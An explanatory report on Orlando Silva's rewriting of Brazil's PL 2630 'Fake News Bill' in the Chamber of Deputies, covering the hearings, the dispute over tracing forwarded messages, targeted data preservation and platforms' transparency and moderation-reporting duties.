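# Orlando Silva as rapporteur of Brazil's "Fake News Bill" (PL 2630) in the Chamber of Deputies, 2020–2022

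## What was the bill, and how did Orlando Silva's working group rewrite it?

PL 2630, or Bill 2630 of 2020, is a Brazilian bill on the duties of social networks, search engines and messaging services. Its formal title is the Brazilian Law of Freedom, Responsibility and Transparency on the Internet, but most Brazilians know it as the Fake News Bill. The Senate passed a first version in June 2020. In the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, a group of 13 members rewrote it in the second half of 2021, and in April 2022 the full Chamber declined to fast-track the new text.

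Orlando Silva, a deputy for São Paulo from the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB), wrote that new text. He was the bill's rapporteur, the member who studies a bill, reports on it and drafts changes for colleagues to vote on. He knew the field from serving as the Chamber's rapporteur for the 2018 general data protection law (LGPD).

### The Senate's version

Senator Alessandro Vieira, of the Cidadania party in the north-eastern state of Sergipe, filed the bill in 2020. Deputies Felipe Rigoni and Tabata Amaral, who shared an office with him, contributed to it, according to the *Roteiro de Trabalho*, the Chamber work plan that Silva later drew up. Vieira presented the matter as a pandemic emergency. More than 30,000 Brazilians had died of Covid-19, and he told colleagues that lies kill in a pandemic, according to the Senate's transcript of the session.

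The Senate moved quickly despite delaying the vote. Its president, Davi Alcolumbre, called off a vote planned for 2 June after what the newspaper Brasil de Fato described as an attempt by the Senate's rapporteur, Angelo Coronel, to rush through a replacement text without debate. A vote set for 25 June was postponed to 30 June. Coronel had released his latest version minutes before the session, according to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2020), a coalition of digital-rights groups that had campaigned for more time. Critics also objected to voting on such a complex bill while the pandemic kept the committees from their usual technical discussions, the news site Congresso em Foco reported. Senators filed 152 amendments, according to *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei nº. 2630/2020*, by Robl Filho, Possa and colleagues. Coronel produced four official versions and made further changes on the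 floor. The final vote was 44 to 32 with two abstentions, according to Congresso em Foco.

The text that reached the Chamber had 36 articles in seven chapters. It covered social networks and private messaging services with more than two million users, according to *Brazil’s Senate approves Bill on fake news* (2020), a note by the law firm BMA. The other details here come from the Câmara dos Deputados' *Relatório do Grupo de Trabalho Aperfeiçoamento da Legislação Brasileira*, the final report of Silva's group. The first chapter set out principles and definitions. The long second chapter banned inauthentic accounts and unlabelled automated ones, allowed for identity checks, and gave users a right to appeal when a service took down their posts. It also capped message forwarding, and its article 10 required services to keep records for tracing messages. Social networks had to publish quarterly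 reports and label advertising and boosted content (posts whose reach someone has paid to extend).

One of the remaining chapters regulated the accounts of politicians and public bodies. Another created a Council for Transparency and Responsibility on the Internet, which would write a code of conduct for Congress to approve. Companies could set up a self-regulation body. Courts could issue warnings or impose fines of up to 10% of a corporate group's revenue in Brazil. The final provisions required companies to appoint legal representatives in the country and tightened the registration of prepaid phones.

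Even Vieira called the bill a first step, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parlamentares reagem à aprovação do PL das Fake News pelas redes sociais* (2020). Notife's *El Senado brasileño aprobó una polémica ley contra las “fake news”* (2020) reported that Facebook, Google, Twitter and WhatsApp jointly objected that it conflicted with the right to privacy. In Crusoé's *Os obstáculos ao projeto das fake news na Câmara*, President Jair Bolsonaro predicted that the Chamber would stop the bill and noted that he could still veto it. In the same article, Carlos Jordy, a deputy leader of the government in the Chamber, argued that the penal code already covered defamation and that having the state sort truth from falsehood would be censorship.

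### Existing law and the route through the Chamber

Vieira's original draft, in the Senado Federal's *PL 2630/2020* (2020), tied the bill to two existing laws. One is the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. Under its article 19, as it stood in these years, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. The rule had the merit of giving platforms little reason to delete lawful posts out of caution, but it also gave them little reason to remove unlawful ones quickly. Article 19 did not settle what a platform owed users whose posts it removed on its own initiative, and much of the later argument was about that question.

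The other law is the LGPD, which governs the handling of personal data. Under its principle of necessity, an organisation should collect no more data than its purpose requires. Silva later used that principle to strike out parts of the Senate text.

The Chamber reviews bills that start in the Senate. If the deputies approve a bill unchanged, it goes to the president for signature or veto. If they amend it, it returns to the Senate for a final decision before going to the president, according to a later Congresso em Foco report on PL 2630. The bill was originally due to go through the Chamber's committees on science and technology, finance and taxation, and constitution and justice before a vote of the full house.

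Congresso em Foco reported that the bill had no rapporteur in the Chamber at the start of July 2020, and that the choice lay with the Chamber's president, Rodrigo Maia, who favoured a law against false news. The Chamber began with public debates. In a newspaper column of 16 July, *Enganos e desenganos na lei das 'fake news'*, Bucci (2020) noted that the panels had opened that week and welcomed the slower pace. The eleven panels included 72 experts and were open to the public on YouTube and through the Chamber's online participation site. According to Silva's work plan, the Chamber's secretariat for participation and digital media coordinated them. Silva's formal authority over the bill dates from June 2021.

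Participants in the panels agreed that Brazil needed a law, that platforms should publish reports on their moderation, and that collecting identity documents from users would be disproportionate and ineffective. They also agreed on cutting off the money behind disinformation, but disagreed about whether that required creating new criminal offenses, about self-regulation, and about the proposed Council. Some feared that very detailed legal requirements on moderation would be hard for small companies to meet and would entrench the dominant platforms.

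Then the bill stalled for more than six months. Bia Barbosa, writing in Congresso em Foco, blamed the change of leadership in the Chamber, the new political alignments of early 2021 and a committee referral that the Chamber later annulled. The Chamber's new president, Arthur Lira, bypassed the ordinary procedure and sent the bill to a special working group.

### Thirteen members and 90 days

Lira created the group on 21 June 2021 through the Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato do Presidente* (2021). He named Bruna Furlan, of the centre-right PSDB, as coordinator and Silva as rapporteur. Seven of the 13 members came from parties of the left or centre-left: two each from PT and PSB, and one each from PDT, PSOL and PCdoB. The other six came from PSDB, PSL, PSC, Republicanos, DEM and Novo. Silva started with a narrow nominal majority, though party labels are a rough guide here. Rigoni, who had helped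 write the original bill, sat for the PSB. The PSL, Bolsonaro's party when he won the presidency, had instructed its senators to vote against the bill.

The act gave the group 90 days from its first meeting, renewable once. The group began work in early July, and on 4 October Lira extended the term by another 90 days. A working group can only advise, so the full Chamber still had to take up the text before it could go back to the Senate.

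Silva planned to hold hearings and then draft a substitute text, a full replacement for the bill's wording. After the members examined the draft, he would put a revised version out for public debate. He also had to deal with bills besides the Senate's, because the Chamber attaches bills on the same subject so that members can consider them together. When he wrote the plan, 63 were already attached, and the adopted substitute lists 77. The Câmara dos Deputados report classifies 35 of these as setting rules for removing or restricting content and 22 as creating crimes.

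### What the witnesses said

The working group counted 27 meetings, 15 of them public hearings, and more than 150 specialists. One of the hearings took place in the science and technology committee.

| Date (2021) | Theme | Among the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Regulatory routes against disinformation | Campaign group Avaaz; the head of NIC.br, which runs Brazil's internet registry |
| 10 August | Transparency and accountability | Facebook; consumer group Idec |
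| 12 August | Moderation and free expression | YouTube; broadcasters; investigative journalists |
| 17 August | Advertising and boosted content | Marcelo Bechara; Alexandre Gibotti |
| 19 August | Shared responsibility for democracy | Facebook; Paulo Rená |
| 24 August | Identifying malicious actors | Data protection authority; Data Privacy Brasil |
| 26 August | Private messaging | WhatsApp; Electronic Frontier Foundation |
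| 31 August | National sovereignty | A federal prosecutor; the Central Bank |
| 2 September | Education | Fact-checkers; media-literacy groups |
| 9 September | Diversity of platforms | Twitter; the government's copyright secretary |
| 14 September | Covid-19 | SaferNet; a pro-vaccine group |
| 16 September | Innovation | Kwai; digital-economy associations |
| 21 September | Criminalisation | Federal Police; electoral lawyers |
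| 23 September | The Marco Civil and liability | TikTok; research centre InternetLab |
| 28 September | Who regulates? | Brazilian Internet Steering Committee; Organization of American States |

Silva signed the report that summarises this testimony, and he had an interest in showing that his text followed from it. Still, the summaries record plenty of disagreement.

Transparency was the least disputed part of the bill. Renata Mielli, of a centre for alternative media, said at the first hearing that it had wider agreement than other parts. The companies mostly argued about how much transparency the law should require. Rebeca Garcia of Facebook warned against a very restrictive law and said that transparency was not an end in itself. Many witnesses also defended content moderation (a platform's decisions to remove, hide, label or demote posts), provided that users were notified and could appeal.

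Felipe Carmona Cantera, the government's copyright secretary, complained that social networks removed posts without giving users reasons or a chance to defend themselves. Digital-rights groups largely shared that complaint, but he also defended the government's remedy, a provisional measure (an executive order with immediate legal force) that restricted removals. Five days later, Estela Aranha, of the criminal-law institute IBCCrim, told the working group that Brazil needed more moderation.

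The witnesses disagreed more about self-regulation. Ana Paula Bialer preferred it to prescriptive law with penalties because she thought it coped better with rapid innovation, and she cited the European code of conduct. Ricardo Campos, of the Legal Grounds Institute, recommended regulated self-regulation on the German model, in which companies run their own oversight body under externally approved rules. Jonas Valente, a communications researcher, thought that general rules had already failed and wanted a public supervisor. Leandro Alvarenga Miranda, speaking for credit-information bureaus, opposed the whole idea because, he argued, it shifted the state's responsibility onto companies and exposed them to punishment for other people's wrongdoing. Pedro Vaca, the special rapporteur for freedom of expression at the Organization of American States, warned against both excessive regulation and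 relying on self-regulation alone.

The witnesses were much more cautious about new crimes than the sponsors of those 22 bills. None of the seven speakers on 21 September asked for a broad offence of spreading false news. Marlon Reis, an anti-corruption campaigner, wanted to reserve criminal law for organisations that pay for mass campaigns to sway elections. Fernando Neisser, an electoral lawyer, wanted the law to target the structures that distribute falsehoods rather than the content. Valdemar Latance Neto, a Federal Police officer, said that creating a crime the police lack the means to investigate only breeds frustration. Marcelo Träsel, president of the investigative journalists' association Abraji, had opposed a disinformation offence in August, partly because many such proposals were aimed at news companies.

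The remaining question was who should be the supervisor. Marcos Dantas, a member of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), said the Senate's proposed Council would largely duplicate his committee's work. Barbosa, appearing for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, also thought CGI.br, which brings together government, business, civil society and academia, was the right body. Fernanda Domingos, a federal prosecutor, had assumed the Council would be created and asked for seats on it for prosecutors, judges and the bar. No one from the consumer agencies sought the role, and the director of Procon in the Federal District said that such agencies had no unit for policing false news, even in consumer markets.

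Participants also disagreed over whether to reopen article 19. Márcio Novaes, for the broadcasters, wanted platforms to have responsibilities like those of traditional media. Marco Antonio Sabino, of the business school IBMEC, saw no need for any change and predicted that wider liability would push platforms to delete anything suspect. Francisco Brito Cruz of InternetLab proposed adding to the Marco Civil without reforming it, because article 19 does not cover the harm a platform does by wrongly removing a post. Silva's text takes a similar approach. The Marco Civil amendment he explains in his opinion concerns the keeping of connection records and does not change article 19.

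### From first draft to adopted text

Silva filed his first formal draft on 28 October 2021 and his second on 22 November. The adopted report misprints these dates as "28/20/2021" and "22/1/2021", but the sequence of events establishes the correct ones. Jonas Valente, who had testified in August, wrote in Congresso em Foco about a meeting on Thursday the 4th at which the group took up the first draft, which must be 4 November. The second draft came after that meeting and before 1 December.

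At the November meeting, members jointly asked for more time. Valente expected a decision the following week, but it took a month. He attributed the resistance to technology companies, whose objections sympathetic deputies had voiced in the meeting, and thought the companies were trying to cut back the transparency duties. He also feared that the draft would loosen the rules by letting platforms write the code of conduct, with CGI.br only setting guidelines and certifying the result.

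On 9 November the group heard 25 outside participants on the draft. Google argued that several articles made no sense for search engines, which have no followers, and the e-commerce chamber camara-e.net wanted search engines out of the bill. Valente replied that their inclusion was not artificial. Camara-e.net also asked Silva to drop the penalty of suspending a service and the requirement to have a representative in Brazil. YouTube wanted the definition of messaging to clearly exclude email. Diogo Coutinho, an economic-law professor who had earlier spoken for payment companies, proposed that the law apply only above about 21 million users. Mielli and Fabro Steibel, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio, asked Silva to remove an article on paying news publishers, but the broadcasters' association Abratel welcomed the article. Barbosa, now speaking for CGI.br, said the powers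 proposed for the committee suited it but some of its members were uneasy about them.

Comparing these requests with the adopted text suggests that the companies persuaded Silva in November on points of definition but not on most structural ones. The text excludes email and sets the threshold at 10 million registered users, five times the Senate's figure and less than half of Coutinho's. It still covers search engines and keeps the provisions on suspension, a local representative and payment for journalism.

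The earlier hearings influenced the text more clearly. On 31 August, Domingos and the lawyer Patrícia Peck Pinheiro had said that companies should have to appoint a representative in Brazil but not base an office there, and Silva's text has the same rule. He deleted the Senate's article on confirming users' identities, citing the LGPD's necessity principle, and dropped the ban on inauthentic accounts because it threatened pseudonyms and satire. He replaced the Council with CGI.br and added a chapter on media education, which fact-checkers and researchers had requested on 2 September. He also took part of his definition of a social network from a rival bill by the Bolsonaro government, although several witnesses had attacked that bill's limits on moderation.

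Silva went further on criminal law than many witnesses wanted, though not nearly as far as most of the attached bills. The new offence covers people who promote or finance coordinated mass messaging through automated accounts or other means that the platform does not supply. The messages must contain claims the person knows are false, and they must cause physical harm or be capable of compromising an election. The penalty is one to three years in prison and a fine. *Propostas contra fake news têm embate sobre liberdade, privacidade e punição* (2021), a review of the bill published by Jornal do Tocantins that December, singled out the offence as one that might be in force by the next election and as a source of much disagreement over free expression.

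On 1 December Silva submitted an amended opinion that included members' suggestions, and the group approved the base text the same day. It voted on the members' remaining proposals on 7 December, completing the text that Silva would try to bring to the floor.

### Silva's case for a law

Silva explained his reasons in the opinion that accompanies the adopted text in the Câmara dos Deputados report. He acknowledged that the internet has widened free expression by letting anyone publish without an intermediary. But he argued that abundant information makes attention scarce, and that publishers who need attention turn to false stories and clickbait. Competing versions of the truth then make verified facts hard to recognise. He thought the effects on democracy could be fatal, because disinformation sways elections and drives dissenting voices out of debate. He also pointed to the intimidation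 of journalists and to people who produce distorted news for political or commercial gain.

Silva cites one statistic, from a 2018 paper in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. He writes that the top 1% of false stories reach on average up to 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reach more than a thousand. The figure for true stories is correct, but the paper gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 people for the top 1% of false-news cascades on Twitter. Silva presented the upper end of that range as something like an average. The study still shows that false stories reach more people than true ones, but it covers only Twitter, and Brazilian legislators were at least as worried about WhatsApp.

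His foreign examples are uneven too. Germany's 2017 law requires large social networks to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. France's 2018 law lets a judge act within 48 hours, in the three months before an election, against false claims spread deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means. Both show that democracies had legislated on the subject, but Silva adopted neither mechanism. His text does, like the German law, give a role to an outside body that the companies maintain. His European Union example is the proposed Digital Markets Act, which is competition law. The companion proposal, the Digital Services Act, deals with moderation and would have been a better example.

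Silva saw the United States as a warning, because in his reading its courts had stretched section 230, a 1990s provision that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, until platforms had an editor's rights without the duties. He wanted to restore the balance while keeping regulation to a minimum, although he also called his proposal comprehensive and bold. He turned down bills that went beyond that minimum by proposing compulsory fact-checking, a new regulatory agency, or crimes aimed mainly at individuals who create or forward a false story.

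## What happened to the rule on tracing forwarded messages?

Silva also rejected Article 10, a central part of the Senate's text. It would have required messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram to keep records of who forwarded a widely shared message, so that investigators could later trace its path. Silva replaced it with limits on mass messaging and a narrower power for judges.

### What article 10 required

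The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) reproduces the article in full in its report on traceability. Under the article, a message counted as mass-forwarded once more than five users had sent it to groups, broadcast lists or similar within 15 days. The service then had to record which users had forwarded it, when, and how many people received it in total, and keep these records for three months while protecting the privacy of the content.

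If a message reached fewer than 1,000 users in total, the duty to keep records did not apply and the service had to destroy them. Only a court could order access to the records, and only to obtain evidence for a criminal investigation or prosecution over the mass forwarding of illegal content.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a message spreads as follows, and nobody belongs to two of the groups.

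| Day | Who sends it | New recipients | Total recipients | Total senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, to two groups of 150 | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| 2 | Bruno and Carla, to one group of 200 each | 400 | 700 | 3 |
| 3 | Davi, Elisa and Fábio, to one group of 120 each | 360 | 1,060 | 6 |

On the third day the message passes both thresholds, and the service must hold a record naming all six senders. If it started logging only then, it would have Davi, Elisa and Fábio but not the first three, and it could not tell that the total had passed 1,000. To comply, it has to log Ana's message on day 1, when nothing distinguishes it from any other group message, so it has to log all the others too. If one group message in 10,000 eventually reached the threshold, the service would log 10,000 messages for each one it needed to keep.

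EFF's *Nota técnica da Electronic Frontier Foundation sobre o PL 2630/2020* (2023), a critique of the Senate text by a US digital-rights group, also argues that in practice any message to a group or list would trigger the duty. ITS Rio argues that services would have to monitor private messages too. The article's wording better supports the narrower claim, since it counts only messages sent to groups and lists. ITS Rio also concedes that a service might in theory send the data to its servers only when a message enters a group.

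The 15-day period causes another problem, which ITS Rio also describes. Suppose Ana posts a message on day 1, but it spreads widely only in the third week. If the 15 days start with her post, the message falls outside the rule, and anyone running a campaign could time it to avoid the rule. If the service looks back 15 days from the moment the message qualifies, it may already have deleted Ana's record, and the trail would begin with someone who only forwarded the message.

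### The dispute at the hearings

Pablo Ortellado, a professor at the University of São Paulo, defended article 10 at the hearing of 26 August 2021. He argued that people use messaging services for harmful mass communication as well as private conversation. He said that the opacity of forwarding encourages crime and that investigators lack the technical means to find where an illegal message started. Ivar Hartmann, a professor at the business school Insper, said the article's conditions would limit tracing to a tiny share of messages and that investigators would need a court order to see the records. Both men denied that the rule would break encryption.

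Hartmann was right about the records that a service would keep for three months, but not about those it would have to create first. In the example above, the service would keep the records only because the message reached 1,060 people. Had it stopped at 700, the service would still have logged three people's forwards and then deleted the records. Danilo Doneda, a data-protection scholar, had told the hearing of 24 August that tracing was a mass measure that conflicted with collecting as little data as possible, and that limiting it to groups did not solve this. Veridiana Alimonti, an analyst at EFF, likewise called it mass retention of data in advance.

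The data in question are metadata, which is information about a communication, such as its sender and time, not its content. Aguiar, Bioni and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rastreabilidade, metadados e direitos fundamentais*, a technical note for the research group Data Privacy Brasil, that metadata can reveal a person's habits and contacts in detail. They also object that collecting it before anyone is under suspicion treats the whole population as suspects. They cite the EU's top court, which struck down a 2006 directive on retaining communications data partly for that reason.

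However, Brazil's Marco Civil already requires providers to keep logs of when users connect to the internet and access applications. ITS Rio replies that article 10 would have tied people to what they sent, which those logs do not do.

On encryption, the two sides were partly arguing about different things. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Ortellado said that the operator already stored forwarded messages on its server and could keep the record without decrypting anything. But according to EFF, WhatsApp's protocol prevents the company's server from distinguishing a forward from any other message. ITS Rio says the service has access to delivery information, much as a postal service has access to addresses, and deletes it after use. If EFF and ITS Rio are right, article 10 required new data and a new way of collecting it.

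The service would also need a way to tell that Ana's message and Fábio's were the same. One option is a hash, a short code computed from the content, so that identical messages produce identical codes. The server could compare codes without reading messages, which supports Ortellado and Hartmann's claim in the narrow sense. But anyone with a copy of a message and access to the records could confirm who had sent it. EFF gives the example of someone who wants to punish a leak. An official with the leaked text could find the people who had forwarded it without decrypting anything.

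Diego Canabarro of the Internet Society told the hearing that tracing breaks encryption. ITS Rio, which also opposed the article, makes the more defensible objection that tracing would weaken the protection but would not, at least in theory, give the service access to the content. That objection is still serious, because encryption is meant to stop outsiders from confirming a guess about what someone wrote, as well as from reading it.

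WhatsApp, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, opposed the rule. Its public-policy director, Dario Durigan, said that the company had shortened forwarding chains and barred bulk messaging without tracing anyone, and that article 10 would expose the users behind every mass-forwarded message. Many outside the company also objected. At the Chamber's 2020 panel on private messaging, speakers largely agreed that storing metadata was dangerous for privacy and would not identify who first wrote the disinformation, according to the Câmara dos Deputados report. Jaqueline Abreu, a researcher and member of a commission of jurists on data protection, told the 2021 working group that the law already provided for interception and for search and seizure, but that the police lacked money and training.

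### Would the records identify an author?

In the example, a court order would produce six names, with Ana's first, but it would not show that Ana wrote the message. She might have copied the text from a website, or received it in a one-to-one message and been the first to post it to a group. EFF and ITS Rio both stress this difference between introducing a message and creating it.

The chain is also easy to break. Copying and pasting a text instead of forwarding it may start a new chain, and so may changing a comma, because that alters the hash. It is also unclear whether Brazilian law would apply to foreign phone numbers. Aguiar and colleagues point out that a professional operation could write a script to produce many slightly different versions of a text, while ordinary people who forwarded it out of conviction would remain in the records.

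Instead of using hashes, each phone could attach the first sender's number to the message. But EFF notes that someone using an unofficial version of the app could delete that number or replace it with an innocent person's. The server could prevent this only by seeing much more of what users do.

Even an accurate record does not show why someone forwarded a message. Aguiar and colleagues retell an example from the newspaper Folha de São Paulo in which a journalist sends a message to three groups, colleagues pass it to fact-checkers, and two fact-checkers send it back. All six people end up in the stored chain, including the two fact-checkers.

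Article 10 was aimed at people responsible for mass forwarding, and a record of who forwarded a message would have been relevant evidence, especially if the same accounts recurred across many messages. Ortellado's complaint that investigators could not reconstruct a message's path was also valid. But the rule was weakest against the organised campaigns that most worried legislators, because their operators had the most reason and the best means to evade it. This weakness, more than the encryption argument, makes it hard to justify logging everyone's group messages.

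### What Silva put in its place

Silva wrote in his opinion that tracing could create mass surveillance by storing huge volumes of metadata. He feared that the authorities might use the data for preventive monitoring, which could intimidate people and violate the presumption of innocence and the secrecy of communications. He attributed this warning to many of the speakers at the hearings. He proposed slowing the spread of messages instead.

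Article 12 of his substitute text therefore tells messaging services to design their platforms to keep communication interpersonal and limit mass distribution. Services must:

- limit the forwarding of messages to multiple recipients, at a level set by the code of conduct;
- allow broadcast lists only between people who have each other in their contacts;
- obtain users' consent before anyone adds them to a group or list, and switch off permission for such additions by default.

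The Senate text already limited forwarding and required consent for groups. Silva's main addition was the contacts rule. He also added a ban on selling software for mass messaging and a requirement that services detect and block such tools. Article 14 requires users of business accounts to declare that they will not use them for election or party propaganda. The service must block a business account that sends messages outside its commercial purpose.

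Valente, who had criticised other parts of the draft, considered the new messaging rules a substantial improvement on the Senate's. On 9 November, WhatsApp's Durigan acknowledged progress but said that the forwarding limit in article 12 still interfered too broadly with the company's business model and would make the service worse for users. He added that people could get round the limit with foreign SIM cards.

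The first complaint seems inconsistent with his August testimony, in which he had presented shorter forwarding chains as one of WhatsApp's successes. It makes more sense as an objection to outsiders setting the limit. The adopted article leaves the exact limit to the code of conduct, so it is unclear how much the article would have changed WhatsApp's practice.

### Records for named suspects

Silva wrote article 13 for criminal investigations. It lets a judge order a service to preserve and hand over records of named users' interactions for up to 15 days, renewable to a maximum of 60 if the evidence is indispensable. The records include the date and time of each message or audio call sent or received, but the service may not link them to the content of the communications. The article bars generic requests and requests beyond the service's technical limits.

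The judge must also consider the conditions in Brazil's 1996 wiretapping law. That law bars interception when there is no reasonable sign that the person took part in a crime, when other evidence would be enough, or when the offence carries only *detenção*, the lighter form of custody.

Several groups had already proposed moving from blanket retention to targeted preservation. Aguiar and colleagues compared four texts by how far they intruded on fundamental rights:

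| Proposal | Approach | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Senate's article 10 | Advance records of forwarding chains | Very high |
| João Brant's alternative | Three months of records, including the first sender's account or phone number | Very high |
| Flávia Lefèvre and Canabarro's text, backed by Doneda | Future records of specific suspects; police or prosecutors can request preservation before a judge rules | Medium |
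| The Chamber's commission of jurists | Future records of specific suspects, with a judge deciding first | Low |

The jurists, whose rapporteur was the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, had presented their text in September 2020 while drafting a bill on data protection in criminal investigations. It allowed at most two extensions and required deletion of the records within 15 days. Aguiar and colleagues considered it the most proportionate option. They faulted the Lefèvre–Canabarro text for letting the authorities begin preservation with only an administrative request and for not specifying which metadata a judge could demand.

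Silva's article falls between the two. It defines the main records, but it also lets police and prosecutors ask a service to preserve data before they go to court. They have 30 days to seek a judge's authorisation. If they miss the deadline or the judge refuses, the service must delete the data within 10 days of being told. The judge may also request other information the service already holds from the previous 60 days, such as complaints about the user or a past suspension. EFF considered court orders for a specific user's future records more proportionate than article 10, provided the law did not force companies to re-engineer their services. Silva's reference to technical limits partly meets that condition.

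Article 13, however, cannot do what article 10 was designed to do. If police discovered Ana's message on day 3, they could not use it to work back through the earlier forwards. They would first need grounds to suspect Ana, and the preserved records would then show whom she contacted and when, but not whether she sent that message. Silva wrote that his messaging rules, taken together, would make it possible to identify the author of disinformation. That claim is too strong because article 13 bans linking records to content, though the article might help investigators map a suspected network.

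### The rules on users' identities

Silva applied similar reasoning to two other Senate articles. Article 7 let social networks and messaging services demand identification, including a valid identity document, when, for example, someone complained that an account had broken the law. EFF warned that a harasser could file a false complaint to unmask someone, and that a vague duty to detect accounts used unlawfully could lead services to monitor everyone. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede objected that several articles of the bill retained the idea of identifying users in general.

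Silva also cited the LGPD's necessity principle and argued that platforms were not experts in verifying identities and should not become so. He deleted the bill's definition of an "identified account" because he wanted the law to focus on disinformation, but he kept an identity check for people who pay to boost posts.

The Senate's article 8 concerned accounts tied to phone numbers that the operators had cancelled. Silva removed it because it would add another barrier to internet access for poor users, and because phone companies and messaging services would have to connect their databases, which would harm privacy and security. He added that people could easily evade the rule with foreign or temporarily rented numbers. Durigan made much the same argument against the forwarding limit, which Silva kept.

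Silva still supported some compulsory storage of metadata. His text doubled, from six months to one year, how long applications must keep records that unambiguously tie a user to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. He said this would match the period already required of connection providers and help investigators identify people who commit crimes online.

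## What would Silva's text have required of platforms?

Only three of the 42 articles the working group adopted in December 2021 contain the messaging rules. Much of the rest covers how large platforms moderate posts, sell advertising and account for both. The full wording is in the Câmara dos Deputados report.

Silva revised the text again before the April vote. ITS Rio's *10 pontos de atenção sobre o PL das Fake News (PL 2630/20)* (2022) examined the version of 28 March, and its *9 pontos de atenção sobre o PL das Fake News (PL 2630/20)* (2022) examined the one put forward for a vote three days later. Both notes list the institute's concerns, but neither discusses researchers' access to data, the penalties or the proposed crime.

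### Which services it covered

Article 2 applies to social networks, search engines and messaging services that operate for profit and have more than 10 million registered users in Brazil, wherever the company is based. It exempts non-profit online encyclopedias, scientific and educational repositories, platforms for open-source software, and closed video or voice meetings. The definitions also leave out email, as well as search tools that serve only online shopping. Silva wrote in his opinion that he had also excluded messaging apps for corporate use, but the adopted definition does not exclude them.

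The Senate had left search engines out. In September 2020 the Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Chamber to add them, arguing that people also use them to spread disinformation and that they too profit from advertising. But the threshold suits search engines poorly because it counts registered users, and most people can search without an account. A search engine that registered nobody would escape the law however large it was. Article 2 also leaves open whether an account opened for a company's email service counts towards its search engine.

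The threshold and the three types of service were the same in March. ITS Rio objected that the rules on moderation still left out other kinds of internet company, whereas the Marco Civil had set general rules for all of them.

The version of 28 March also classed every covered service as a "means of social communication", like a newspaper or broadcaster. The aim was to apply to these services an electoral law that punishes candidates and parties for misusing the media, as the electoral court was already doing. ITS Rio warned that the wording was much broader than that aim and might make platforms responsible for users' posts, as editors are for what they publish. It proposed a sentence limited to election abuses. ITS Rio did not raise the point again in its note of 31 March, which suggests that Silva had removed or narrowed the clause.

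### The half-yearly reports

Article 9 requires social networks and messaging services to publish a report in Portuguese within 30 days of the end of each half-year. The Senate had wanted quarterly reports from social networks. Silva's opinion mentions more frequent reports during elections and public emergencies, but the adopted article does not require them.

Each report must include:

- the number of users connecting from Brazil and of active Brazilian users;
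- how many posts and accounts the company acted against, broken down by rule, by type of action and by how it detected the problem;
- how many users asked for a review, and how many decisions the company reversed;
- how many people, on average, had seen or interacted with a post before the company acted;
- the size of the moderation teams, how the company hires them, and their working languages, qualifications and demographic make-up;
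- changes to the company's rules, with a general reason for each.

Article 10 adapts the list for search engines, which must also report how many pages they removed from their results under court orders. They must report user numbers only if they register users and require them to log in.

At the meeting of 9 November, Kalianna Puppi called some of the draft's requirements unworkable, such as the number of Brazilian users. Francisco Brito Cruz of InternetLab defended reports specific to Brazil and moderation teams that work in Portuguese, in effect answering the broader complaint. Ivar Hartmann of Insper said that European law requires as much but spreads its requirements across several provisions, which makes the Brazilian list look more demanding than it is.

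The March text still required team statistics. These would help show whether a company had enough Portuguese speakers to judge Brazilian posts, though the benefit of knowing moderators' nationality is less clear.

Article 11 requires all covered services to "facilitate" academic research institutions' access to disaggregated data, subject to data protection and intellectual property. Such data would let researchers study individual cases or small groups instead of national totals. Laura Moraes of Avaaz had argued in August that researchers need data to learn what happens inside platforms, and Juliano Maranhão of the Legal Grounds Institute later recommended access for well-defined projects. Because article 11 sets no deadline or procedure for requests, a company could comply slowly and reveal little. The article also leaves out journalists and campaign groups.

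Silva intended the reports to serve Congress as well. Article 40 requires a review of the law within five years, based on the reports. According to Insper, he repeated the point in May 2022 and said that the bill addressed democracy and free expression, not only business concerns.

### What companies had to disclose about automated moderation

Platforms use software to find posts that may break their rules, and sometimes to remove them without a person looking. At the hearing of 23 September 2021, TikTok's Marília Monteiro said that automated means had stopped 150 million videos from being created. The December text requires each company to explain how it uses such systems and how they work. It must publish:

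- the rate at which they actively detect rule-breaking content, for each type of content;
- the criteria on which they operate and how accurate they are, without compromising their security against malicious actors;
- information about the data used to train them, and how the company monitors, measures and controls bias.

The article defines neither "active detection" nor "accuracy", and the choice of definition matters a great deal. Suppose a network carries a million posts, of which 1,200 break a rule. Its filter removes 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. Users report the other 300 violations, which the company also removes.

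| Possible measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts that the filter found | 1,000 of 1,300 | 77% |
| Violations that the filter found | 900 of 1,200 | 75% |
| Filter removals that were correct | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| All posts that the filter judged correctly | 999,600 of 1,000,000 | 99.96% |

A company could truthfully publish the last figure as its accuracy even though one in ten of the filter's removals was wrong. The count of reversed decisions would help, because article 9 breaks it down by method of detection. But the report would show only 20 mistakes if just 20 of the 100 people whose posts the filter wrongly removed asked for a review and won.

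Silva's text would have required platforms to provide information about a filter's training data, but not the data themselves. Such a filter usually learns from examples that people have already labelled. If few of those examples come from Brazil, it may misread local slang or jokes, and an overall accuracy figure could hide the problem.

By March, Silva's text no longer required companies to explain how they trained these tools, according to ITS Rio. It still required them to describe the types of automated tools they used and publish detection rates for each type of content. It is unclear from ITS Rio's account whether the separate duties on accuracy and bias survived.

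Even the reduced version worried the institute, which argued that reports could reveal the strong and weak points of each platform's moderation and so guide people who wanted to exploit them. Brasscom, a technology-industry association, had made a similar argument in November and added that disclosure could expose trade secrets.

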